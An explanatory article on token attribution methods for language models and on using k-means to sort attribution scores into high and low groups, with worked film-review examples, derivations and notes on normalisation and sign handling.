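# Sorting tokens into high and low contribution with k-means, and what the labels can show

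## What are attribution scores, and why split them into two groups?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. The model in the example gives "No" a probability of about 36% of coming next. An attribution score is a number representing how much one input token contributed to an output, such as that 36%, and an attribution method is a procedure for computing these scores. People use the scores to find out why a model produced a strange answer, or whether it relies on a word that shouldn't matter.

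A long list of attribution scores is awkward to work with, so a common next step is to sort the tokens into a high group and a low group. K-means clustering can do this. When set to find two clusters, the algorithm looks for two averages and puts each score with the nearer one. The meaning of the two labels depends on what the scores measure, which varies more than the word "contribution" suggests.

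### Choosing the output to explain

Scoring the tokens requires picking an output first. If the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the natural choice is the probability of the class it predicted. If the model writes text, the usual choice is the log-probability of the next token, which is the natural logarithm of its probability (about −1.02 for the 36% above). Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probabilities add up.

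Attribution scores can also explain why a model produced one output rather than another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary methods usually gave the top score to the last token, "from", which explains why the next word was a verb ending in "-ing" but not why that verb was "barking". Yin and Neubig then compared "barking" with different alternatives, keeping the model, sentence and prediction the same. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood out. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out instead.

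Yin and Neubig also tested this on sentence pairs that isolate a point of grammar, such as "themselves" against "herself" after "many teenagers", where we know in advance which word should matter. Scores for the difference between two outputs were mostly better at identifying that word than ordinary scores, which were not always better than random numbers. So a high label on a token means little unless we know which output, or which difference between outputs, the score is for.

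The number of scores grows with the length of the output. Eight input tokens and a six-token answer produce 48 scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens, unless the user adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and explains the total.

### Three families of method

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of attribution method, including some that rely on attention weights (the weights a model uses to mix information between tokens). Three families are enough to show how much the choice of method matters. Below, $f$ is the chosen output and $a_i$ is the score of token $i$.

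**Leave-one-out removal** is the simplest. Take the token out, run the model again and see how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the full input and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies the same formula to the log-probability of a response, removing sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens. Scoring $n$ pieces of text takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, which requires a lot of compute when the input is long.

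You can take out a token in different ways. You can delete it and close the gap, which measures the effect of a shorter sentence. You can also keep its place and replace its content with zeros, as Yin and Neubig do. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the place too but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it, which measures the effect of not knowing that one word.

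Leave-one-out can also give a near-zero score to a passage that supports the answer, which is a well-known flaw. Suppose two sentences in a prompt both give the date of a battle. If either is removed, the other still supplies the date, so both score close to zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the same effect when the second copy of the fact is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

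**Shapley values** deal with the duplicate sentences better. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with no tokens, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves when token $i$ arrives. Then average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the classic formula, which reads as follows with $N$ for the set of all $n$ tokens:

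$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

$S$ runs over every subset of the other tokens, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that subset comes before token $i$. If either of the two sentences about the battle is enough to determine the answer, each now gets half the credit. The scores also add up to the difference between the output with all the tokens and the output with none. Twenty tokens already have more than a million subsets, so in practice people sample, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that even this takes a couple of hundred model calls or more. Shapley values also require a rule for representing absent tokens, so we again have to choose between deleting and replacing them.

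**Integrated gradients** use gradients computed inside the model. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The gradient alone can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 entirely because of the input.

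Their remedy is to start from a baseline, a reference input that carries no information, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula $x'$ is the baseline and $x_i$ is a single number in an embedding; a token's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. In the flat-function example the method gives the input a score of 1, as it should. It also has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

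$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Between 20 and 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well. If the scores don't add up as completeness requires, more steps are needed.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros. No real token has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words. Other possible baselines include padding tokens, average embeddings and random text, and Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The straight-line path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep the same formal properties, except possibly equal treatment of inputs that play equal roles. The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients were unique in certain respects.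 In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples, but they also give four sets of conditions that only this method meets.

A small example shows how much the families can differ. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate the integrated gradients and Shapley values for this case. Leave-one-out scores are easy to add, because setting either input back to 0 returns the output to 0.

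| Method | Score of the input 1 | Score of the input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct, but each method measures something different. Leave-one-out measures how much the output drops when one input is removed. A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. An integrated gradient adds up the output's sensitivity to an input along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues write of the choice between the Shapley row and the integrated-gradients row that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". But the choice matters when sorting inputs into two groups, because integrated gradients would label one input high and the other low, while the other two methods give no reason to separate them.

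Scores from all three families can be negative, which means that the token lowered the output relative to whatever the method compares it with. Some other methods discard the direction from the start. For example, the gradient norm, which Yin and Neubig also tried, adds up absolute values, so it can't distinguish a token that raised the output from one that lowered it.

### Faithful and plausible

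A set of scores can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model would not need one. They think faithfulness should be measured in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and a strict yes-or-no standard would reject them all.

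So researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. The two standard measures appear in DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the set of selected tokens. Then:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

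$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when the selected tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the selected tokens are kept, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability drops to 0.30 without the selected words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with only the selected words, sufficiency is 0.05.

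The benchmark's results on film reviews show that the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful one. DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by attention weights and by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. Attention matched the human-marked words better, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, which was barely above the 0.259 for random rankings. But removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest hurt the prediction more, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

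These measures are only proxies. Sun notes that removing words can leave text unlike anything the model normally sees, and part of the fall may then come from how unusual the remaining text is.

### Why people want two labels

One reason to split the scores is to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since you can't remove the important tokens until you have decided which ones they are. DeYoung and colleagues used top-n selection, labelling the n highest-scoring tokens as high, with n set to the average length of the human markings in each dataset. They acknowledged that turning scores into a set requires choosing a cut-off, and they also averaged over several set sizes to make the results depend less on that choice.

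Splitting the scores into two groups also helps readers, because a highlighted sentence is easier to take in than a column of decimals. *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) turns graded maps of scores for image pixels into black and white, partly so that non-experts can read them. This also makes attribution methods easier to compare, which was another of the paper's aims, because each method yields a plain region. The regions from different methods mostly overlapped surprisingly little.

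Comparing the scores with human judgement is another reason to split them into two groups, because an annotator either marks a word or doesn't. The labels are more convenient than necessary here, since the agreement figures above come from a measure that covers every possible cut-off without choosing one.

Citation requires a yes-or-no decision about each source. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences in a model's context, meaning the documents that come with a question, to find the ones that led the model to make a given statement. Those sentences may not support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence is still the one to cite, even though nothing in the context may back up what the model wrote. *TokenShapley* (2025) selects the highest-scoring context tokens for each token of the response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*,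 Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) kept only the more important parts of the context and got better answers to questions that draw on several documents.

Finally, labels can be counted. To find out how many sentences a typical answer depends on, *ContextCite* counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. The count was often small even when the context was long. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences seemed to have most of the influence on the response. Liu and colleagues also looked for the few pieces of text that matter, but they used a statistical test for outliers. An attribution method produces only scores, so labeling them always requires a separate rule, and k-means is one of several options.

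Splitting the scores into two groups loses information, whichever rule is used. The tokens in the earlier example, "Can you stop the dog from", might have these invented scores: 0.90 for "dog", 0.45 for "stop", 0.02 for "can", 0.01 for "you", −0.05 for "the" and −0.40 for "from". With two clusters, k-means puts "dog" and "stop" in the high cluster and the other four in the low one. The labels no longer show that "dog" scored twice as much as "stop", or even that it scored higher. They also lose the sign, so "you", which did almost nothing, gets the same label as "from", which counted strongly against the output. Grobrügge and colleagues lose the sign earlier, because they set every negative value to zero before splitting the scores.

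## How does k-means divide the scores?

K-means uses only the scores, not the words or their order, so the calculation is the same whether the scores came from leave-one-out removal, Shapley values or integrated gradients. With two clusters, it amounts to choosing one cut-off. Tokens that score above it go in the high cluster and the rest in the low cluster.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attribution method gives these scores for the probability that "The film was slow but the ending was superb" is positive:

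| The | film | was | slow | but | the | ending | was | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.45 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

"Superb" raised the probability a lot, "slow" lowered it, and most other words hardly changed it. We want to sort the tokens by the size of their contribution, whatever its direction, so we take absolute values, which changes the score for "slow" from −0.45 to 0.45. K-means can give different labels if we keep the signs.

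### What k-means minimises

K-means looks for the split with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares. To calculate it, take each score's distance from the mean of its own cluster, square it, and add up the results. If $H$ is the high cluster, $L$ is the low cluster, and $\mu_H$ and $\mu_L$ are their means, then the quantity to minimise is:

$$W = \sum_{i \in H} (a_i - \mu_H)^2 + \sum_{i \in L} (a_i - \mu_L)^2$$

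A small $W$ means every score is close to its cluster's mean, so the two means are a fair summary of the whole list. Because the distances are squared, a score 0.4 away from its mean adds sixteen times as much to $W$ as a score 0.1 away, so k-means often puts a few extreme scores in a cluster of their own.

There is another way to write this that makes the trade-off easier to see. Let $n_H$ and $n_L$ be the sizes of the two clusters, $n$ the number of tokens, and $T$ the total squared distance of all the scores from their overall mean. Then:

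$$T = W + \frac{n_H\, n_L}{n}\,(\mu_H - \mu_L)^2$$

Because $T$ doesn't depend on the split, minimizing $W$ is the same as maximizing $n_H n_L(\mu_H - \mu_L)^2$ (course notes, Queen's University). This product is larger when the means are farther apart and when the clusters are closer in size. With nine tokens, $n_H n_L$ is 8 for a split of one and eight, 14 for two and seven, and 20 for four and five. K-means is therefore mildly biased toward balanced groups, regardless of the model or the sentence.

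### Why the answer is a single cut-off

In the best split, no score can be nearer to the other cluster's mean than to its own, because moving it across would lower $W$. On a number line, the scores nearer to the higher mean are the ones above the halfway point between the two means. So the cut-off is:

$$c = \frac{\mu_H + \mu_L}{2}$$

This means a cluster can't skip over a score. If 0.10 and 0.20 are both in the low cluster, 0.12 must be there too. Nine tokens can form two groups in 255 ways, but once we sort the scores, only eight splits are left to check, one for each gap between neighbours. *Fisher's Natural Breaks Classification complexity proof*, a page from the makers of the geographic modelling program GeoDMS, gives the general count for $n$ values and $k$ clusters as $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$.

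These are the eight splits for the film review:

| High cluster | Mean of low cluster | Mean of high cluster | Halfway point | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.121 | 0.900 | 0.511 | 0.152 |
| slow, superb | 0.074 | 0.675 | 0.375 | **0.130** |
| the above and "ending" | 0.053 | 0.517 | 0.285 | 0.262 |
| the above and "but" | 0.040 | 0.418 | 0.229 | 0.375 |
| the above and "film" | 0.025 | 0.354 | 0.190 | 0.451 |
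| the above and "was" (0.04) | 0.020 | 0.302 | 0.161 | 0.533 |
| the above and "was" (0.03) | 0.015 | 0.263 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| the above and "The" (0.02) | 0.010 | 0.233 | 0.121 | 0.647 |

The best split puts "slow" and "superb" in the high cluster, with a cut-off of 0.375. Any cut-off between 0.20 and 0.45 would produce the same labels.

Putting "superb" alone in the high cluster gives a wider gap between the means than pairing it with "slow" (0.779 against 0.601), but the group sizes are less equal. The products are 8 × 0.779² = 4.85 for "superb" alone and 14 × 0.601² = 5.05 for the pair, so k-means puts the pair in the high cluster by a small margin. If "superb" had scored 0.95 instead of 0.90, it would have been alone there, and "slow" would have moved to the low cluster with its own score unchanged. A high label therefore means high compared with the other tokens in this list.

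Two splits can also tie exactly. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the middle score can join either group, because both splits have a $W$ of 0.5. Its label then depends on how the software breaks ties.

You don't have to recalculate every distance for every split. If $S_H$ and $S_L$ are the sums of the scores in each cluster, then:

$$W = \sum_i a_i^2 - \frac{S_H^2}{n_H} - \frac{S_L^2}{n_L}$$

The first term is the same for every split, and moving one token across the cut-off changes only the two sums and the two counts, so a single pass through the sorted list finds the best split. For the pair "slow" and "superb", the formula gives 1.0799 − 1.35²/2 − 0.52²/7, which is 0.130, as in the table.

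### Lloyd's algorithm and where it stops

Most k-means software doesn't check every split. It uses Lloyd's algorithm, which Stuart Lloyd of Bell Labs proposed in 1957 for encoding signals. With two clusters, the steps are:

1. Choose two starting means.
2. Put each score with the nearer mean.
3. Replace each mean with the average of the scores now in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no score changes cluster.

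Neither repeated step can increase $W$. Moving a score to the nearer mean shortens its distance, and a cluster's average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to its scores. The algorithm therefore has to stop. But *k-means*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, notes that it stops at a local minimum, a split that these steps can't improve. A better split may exist.

That happens with the film review if we use the smallest and largest scores, 0.01 and 0.90, as the starting means. "Slow", at 0.45, is 0.44 from the lower mean and 0.45 from the higher one, so it joins the low cluster. The new means are 0.121 and 0.90. "Slow" is now much nearer to the lower mean, so no score changes cluster and the algorithm stops with "superb" alone in the high cluster and a $W$ of 0.152.

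Lloyd's algorithm can stop only at a split where the halfway point between the cluster means falls in the gap between the two clusters. Two of the eight splits in the table meet that condition, which is why the algorithm can get stuck at the worse one. For "superb" alone, the halfway point is 0.511, which is between 0.45 and 0.90. For "slow" and "superb", it is 0.375, which is between 0.20 and 0.45. Checking that the cut-off is halfway between the means won't reveal the mistake, because both splits pass.

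### Restarts and exact solvers

The starting means determine which of the two splits the algorithm reaches. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine scores as starting means. The 28 pairs without 0.90 all lead to the best split, even 0.01 and 0.02. The other eight pairs leave "superb" alone in its group.

The usual advice is to run the algorithm several times from different starting means and keep the result with the smallest $W$. The documentation for *KMeans* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends restarts because the algorithm "falls in local minima". But by default the library runs it only once. It chooses the starting means with a version of k-means++, which picks one score at random and then favours scores far from it, in proportion to the squared distance.

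Spreading out the starting means usually helps, but here it makes the worse split more likely because the farthest score is nearly always 0.90. Standard k-means++ would include 0.90 in the starting pair about 73% of the time, compared with 22% for a pair chosen purely at random. The scikit-learn version tries several candidates at each step and keeps the best, which makes 0.90 even more likely. With two candidates, a single run would give the worse split about 85% of the time, and ten runs would all miss the best split about one time in five. Ten runs from purely random pairs would all miss it about three times in ten million.

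These figures come from an example with two possible stopping points. Many lists of scores have only one, and then Lloyd's algorithm finds the best split from any start. But you can't tell from one run which kind of list you have. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since it only makes every run return the same split, which may not be the best one.

It's better to avoid the problem. Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, review methods that are certain to find the best clusters for single numbers. With two clusters, checking every gap in the sorted list is enough. For more clusters, the methods build up the answer from smaller problems. Let $D(i, m)$ be the smallest possible sum of squares when the $i$ lowest scores form $m$ clusters, and let $C(j, i)$ be the sum of squares if scores $j$ to $i$ form one cluster.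 Then:

$$D(i, m) = \min_{j}\,\bigl[D(j-1,\, m-1) + C(j, i)\bigr]$$

In the best division, the top cluster starts at some score $j$, and the scores below $j are also split in the best way among the remaining clusters. Dynamic programming uses this fact to build the best division of all the scores from the best divisions of the lower ones. Grønlund and colleagues describe a version whose running time on sorted scores grows in proportion to the number of scores times the number of clusters.

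This shortcut depends on each item being a single number. When each item is a list of numbers, finding the best clusters is NP-hard in general, even with two clusters, so no known method is both exact and fast on every large case. Lloyd's algorithm is therefore a reasonable compromise for most clustering problems, and people may use it on single numbers out of habit. Nielsen (2014), in *Optimal interval clustering*, was surprised that the exact solution wasn't better known. *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem* (2026) uses an exact algorithm from 1965 to solve a one-dimensional k-means problem in a fraction of a second.

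*Ckmeans.1d.dp* (Song and Wang, 2011) introduced an exact solver for the programming language R and compared it with R's built-in k-means. On simulated lists of 10,000 numbers, the built-in version fell further short of the best answer as the number of clusters rose from 2 to 50, even with 20 restarts. These results mostly concern large numbers of clusters, so they don't show how often a two-way split of token scores goes wrong. But Song and Wang also worry about repeatability, which matters with two clusters as well. A token should get the same label every time someone runs the analysis, just as a patient in their example should be put in the same diagnostic group each time from the same test results.

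K-means software numbers the clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 isn't necessarily the high one. In the example on scikit-learn's page, cluster 0 is centred on the larger values. Comparing the two means shows which cluster to label high.

### The same rule under other names

Researchers in other fields have worked on this problem too, so the same split appears under several names.

In image processing, dividing values this way is called Otsu's method. Nobuyuki Otsu published it in 1979 to separate an object from its background by choosing one brightness level as the cut-off. The method tries every level and keeps the one with the smallest variance within the two groups, weighted by their size. That weighted variance is $W$ divided by the number of pixels, so the same cut-off minimizes both. In a Stanford lecture, *Unsupervised Thresholding*, Girod (2013) describes the aim as "same as k-means".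 In *Otsu method and K-means*, Liu and Yu (2009) proved that the two objectives are equivalent and pointed out that Otsu's method searches all the levels, while ordinary k-means only finds a local optimum.

Otsu's method needs a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness level. To use image software on attribution scores, you would first have to round them into bins. With 256 bins between 0.01 and 0.90, each bin is about 0.0035 wide, so the rounding doesn't change how the film review's scores are divided. Much wider bins could combine scores that belong on opposite sides of the cut-off.

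Mapmakers know the rule as Jenks natural breaks. The cartographer George Jenks wanted to colour regions on a map by population or income using only a few shades, without grouping places that were very different. His method sets the boundaries between shades so that the values within each shade vary as little as possible. With two shades, it is k-means with $k = 2$. Mapping software such as ArcGIS uses Jenks natural breaks by default.

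The mathematics is older than either method. W. D. Fisher's 1958 paper *On Grouping for Maximum Homogeneity* dealt with dividing numbers into groups that are as uniform as possible, and GeoDMS credits it with the proof that each group must be an unbroken run of the sorted values. (This is not R. A. Fisher, the better-known statistician.)

These names are useful when looking for software. A program that offers Otsu's method or natural breaks with two classes should give the same labels as exact k-means if it checks every split and doesn't round the scores too coarsely.

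### Has anyone published this use of k-means?

There seems to be no standard reference for running k-means on the token scores of a single input. Papers that turn token scores into labels generally use other rules. *UNIREX*, a 2021 paper on extracting the words that explain a model's classification of a text, describes labelling a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring tokens as the most common approach. It also mentions using a fixed score threshold or the highest-scoring run of adjacent tokens, but not k-means.

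More recent work also uses other rules. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compared several attribution methods with words that people had marked as important. It labelled tokens by top-n selection and, like DeYoung and colleagues, set n from the human markings: 3 for SST-2 (film reviews), 15 for CoLA (sentences that may be ungrammatical) and 9 for HateXplain (hate speech). It removed negative scores first, so "slow" could not have been labelled high in our example.

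Trinh and colleagues label each piece of the context supplied with a question according to whether it shaped the answer or was unnecessary because the model had already learned the fact. They set negative scores to zero, then calculate each piece's share of the total. With 20 pieces, a piece counts as a source if its share is at least one twentieth, the share it would have if every piece contributed equally.

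So anyone who splits token scores with k-means should present the split as their own analysis step and explain why they chose it. They can cite the work on one-dimensional clustering for the calculation, but not for the claim that the high cluster contains the tokens that matter to the model's output. They should also report the attribution method, whether they took absolute values, and whether they used an exact solver. As the film review shows, a reader who doesn't know whether the solver was exact may be unable to reproduce the labels from the same scores.

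### Other uses of k-means with attribution scores

Attribution research uses k-means, but usually for purposes other than splitting scores into high and low. Its use there can make the split look better established than it is.

Researchers can also use clustering to group whole explanations rather than the tokens within one input. They compute a list of scores for each of many inputs or outputs, then group those with similar lists. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this to find inputs that a model processes in similar ways. Each input has one score per connection between parts of the model. The paper compares k-means with two other clustering methods, one of which repeatedly splits the most varied cluster in two.

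The paper also selects the important connections for each input, which is much closer to labelling tokens as high or low. It takes the connections with the largest absolute scores until they account for 99% of the total, rather than using k-means. It then groups the inputs by how much their sets of important connections overlap, which produced better-separated clusters than comparing the raw scores.

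Choosing the number of clusters was harder. The paper used the gap statistic, which compares the clusters in the real data with clusters in random data. When a collection of inputs contained only two or three variants of a task, using it typically gave ten clusters, so inputs of the same variant were split across several of them.

Explanations of different answers to the same prompt can also form clusters. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) took 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 answers to each from the language model Qwen3-8B. They described every answer in two ways, by its meaning and by how much each of many internal features, at each position in the prompt, contributed to it. They designed a clustering method that uses both descriptions and compared it with k-means run on each description separately. K-means on meaning grouped answers that the model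 had produced through different internal features, while k-means on feature contributions grouped answers with different meanings. Their own method had the lowest combined spread in 94% of the settings they tested.

In both studies, a cluster is a set of inputs or answers. It can suggest that a model handles some questions differently from others, but it doesn't label individual tokens as high or low. Each item also has many scores, so the exact method for single numbers doesn't work, and the starting means and number of restarts matter more.

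K-means is also commonly used before there are any scores. SHAP, a popular Python library for computing Shapley values, has a function called kmeans, so searching for "SHAP" and "k-means" together mostly returns results unrelated to high and low labels. According to the documentation for SHAP's KernelExplainer, the library estimates what a model would do without a piece of information by replacing it with values from a background dataset, a collection of typical examples. Using every example can be slow, so the kmeans function shrinks the dataset first.

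A similar function in interpret-community, another Python library, shrinks the dataset by replacing it with a small number of average examples, each weighted by how many real examples it represents. A table of 1,000 customers might become ten average customers, with a weight of 150 for one and 40 for another. This can change the Shapley values slightly, because the model receives different values in place of the missing information, but the output is still one unlabelled score per feature.

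## Do normalisation, sign and the choice of tokens change the labels?

Before clustering the scores, people usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, drop the minus signs, merge word pieces into words or leave out punctuation. Some of these steps can't change which tokens k-means labels high, but others can replace every token in the high cluster.

### Shifting and rescaling

Suppose we multiply every score by a positive number $s$ and add a constant $b$. Each cluster's mean $\mu$ changes in the same way, so $b$ cancels out of every distance and only $s$ remains:

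$$(s a_i + b) - (s\mu + b) = s(a_i - \mu)$$

$$W_{\text{new}} = s^2\, W$$

The factor $s^2$ is the same for every split, so the same split still has the smallest $W$ and the same cluster still has the higher mean.

Three of the most common normalisations have this form. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range. Z-scores subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by the sum turns the scores into shares. Within one prompt, none of these changes the best split. Min-max scaling moves the film review's cut-off from 0.375 to 0.410, but it rescales the scores too, so "slow" and "superb" are still the only words above the cut-off.

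*DePass* (2025) reports both raw and normalised scores, so we can check this on a real model. The method splits the model's internal state into one part per input token and follows each part through the model. The scores add up to the output's logit, the number the model converts into a probability. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the output "Paris", "capital" scored 8.94, "France" scored 5.06 and no other token scored more than 1.20. As shares of the total, these are 0.52, 0.30 and at most 0.07. K-means puts "capital" and "France" in the high cluster with either set of scores.

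Dividing the scores by their sum reverses the order of the tokens when the sum is negative, which happens if the negative scores outweigh the positive ones. If "slow" had a score of −1.50 instead of −0.45, it would be alone in the low cluster before the division and alone in the high cluster after it. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids the reversal.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

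The film review's high cluster contained "slow" only because we took absolute values first. If we keep the signs, "superb" is alone in the high cluster, and "slow" is in the low one with "the" and "was". The low cluster's mean is then 0.009, and "slow" is so far below it that this one word accounts for 78% of $W$.

With signed scores, if "slow" had scored −0.80, the best split would put it alone in the low cluster and the other eight words in the high cluster, including "the" at 0.01. The labels also depend on which class we explain. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to one, so switching classes reverses the sign of every leave-one-out score. K-means finds the same two groups, but "superb" is now alone in the low cluster and every other word is high.

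Absolute values avoid both problems. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on image models, takes absolute values and then rescales each image's scores to run from 0 to 1, because the methods produce scores on very different scales and only some produce negative scores. Of these two steps, only taking absolute values can change the labels when k-means is run on a single input.

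A drawback of dropping the sign is that the high cluster mixes evidence for the output with evidence against it. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a model that detects dementia, reports two averages for each word across all its occurrences. The signed average indicates whether the word tends to support or oppose a prediction of dementia, and the absolute average measures how much the word matters in either direction. A word that pushes the prediction up in half the texts and down in the other half can have a signed average of zero and a large absolute average.

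Another option is to set negative scores to zero. In the film review this also leaves "superb" alone in the high cluster, and would still do so if "slow" scored −0.80. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) found that this worked best for a different purpose, predicting where people look while they listen to a sentence. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at a cake in the picture before anyone mentions it. With negative scores set to zero, the attribution scores reproduced this effect in all four versions of CLIP. Shifting the scores so that the lowest was zero reproduced it in three versions, a softmax in two, and the raw scores in none.

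Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for their task. That conclusion doesn't carry over to film reviews, where the word "slow" is a good reason to doubt that a review is positive. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compared absolute, positive-only and scaled scores for heart recordings, and the best choice depended on which form of the recording the scores came from.

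The stage at which negative scores are removed also matters. In one of their methods, Trinh and colleagues set negative token scores to zero before summing each passage's token scores. A passage whose tokens score 0.5 and −0.5 then gets 0.5 instead of 0. Small random scores no longer cancel out either, so a long passage can get a high total from noise alone.

Absolute values are the natural choice for sorting tokens by how much they mattered, with the sign reported next to each label. Setting negative scores to zero makes more sense when the goal is to find only the tokens that supported the output. Raw signed scores are not well suited to either purpose.

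### Squares, logarithms and softmax

Some transformations keep the order of the scores but change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. K-means depends on those gaps, so the labels can change even though no token has overtaken another. These are the results for the film review:

| Treatment of the scores | High cluster |
|---|---|
| Signed scores | superb |
| Negative scores set to zero | superb |
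| Absolute values | slow, superb |
| Squares | superb |
| Softmax of the absolute values | superb |
| Logarithms of the absolute values | superb, slow, ending, but, film |

Squaring makes large scores stand out more. "Superb" has twice the absolute score of "slow" but four times the squared score, which is enough to put them in different clusters. A softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, has a similar effect, but the labels then also depend on the scale of the scores. If we divide all the absolute values by ten before taking the softmax, "slow" returns to the high cluster.

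Taking logarithms has the opposite effect, because it turns ratios into distances. The gap between 0.04 and 0.10 is small on the original scale, but 0.10 is 2.5 times 0.04, and no other neighbouring values have a larger ratio. The cut-off now falls between these two values, at about 0.074 in the original units, so the labels of "film" and "but" change to high.

Taking logarithms also magnifies differences between scores near zero. If "the" had scored 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would have been alone in the low cluster and the other eight words would all have been labelled high. That difference is negligible, and with sampled Shapley values it could easily be noise. A score of exactly zero has no logarithm.

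*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist in which authors state whether their scores are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or aggregated, and what counts as a feature.

### From embedding numbers to tokens

For gradient-based methods, some of these choices come earlier, when researchers combine the scores for a token's embedding dimensions into one score. With integrated gradients, the standard method is to add them up, which preserves completeness. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. Each prompt token's score is then its share of the total effect of adding the prompt.

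The main alternative is a norm, which measures the size of the whole list of scores and ignores their signs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the $L_2$ norm. For a token whose $d$ embedding numbers have scores $u_1, \dots, u_d$, these are:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^2}$$

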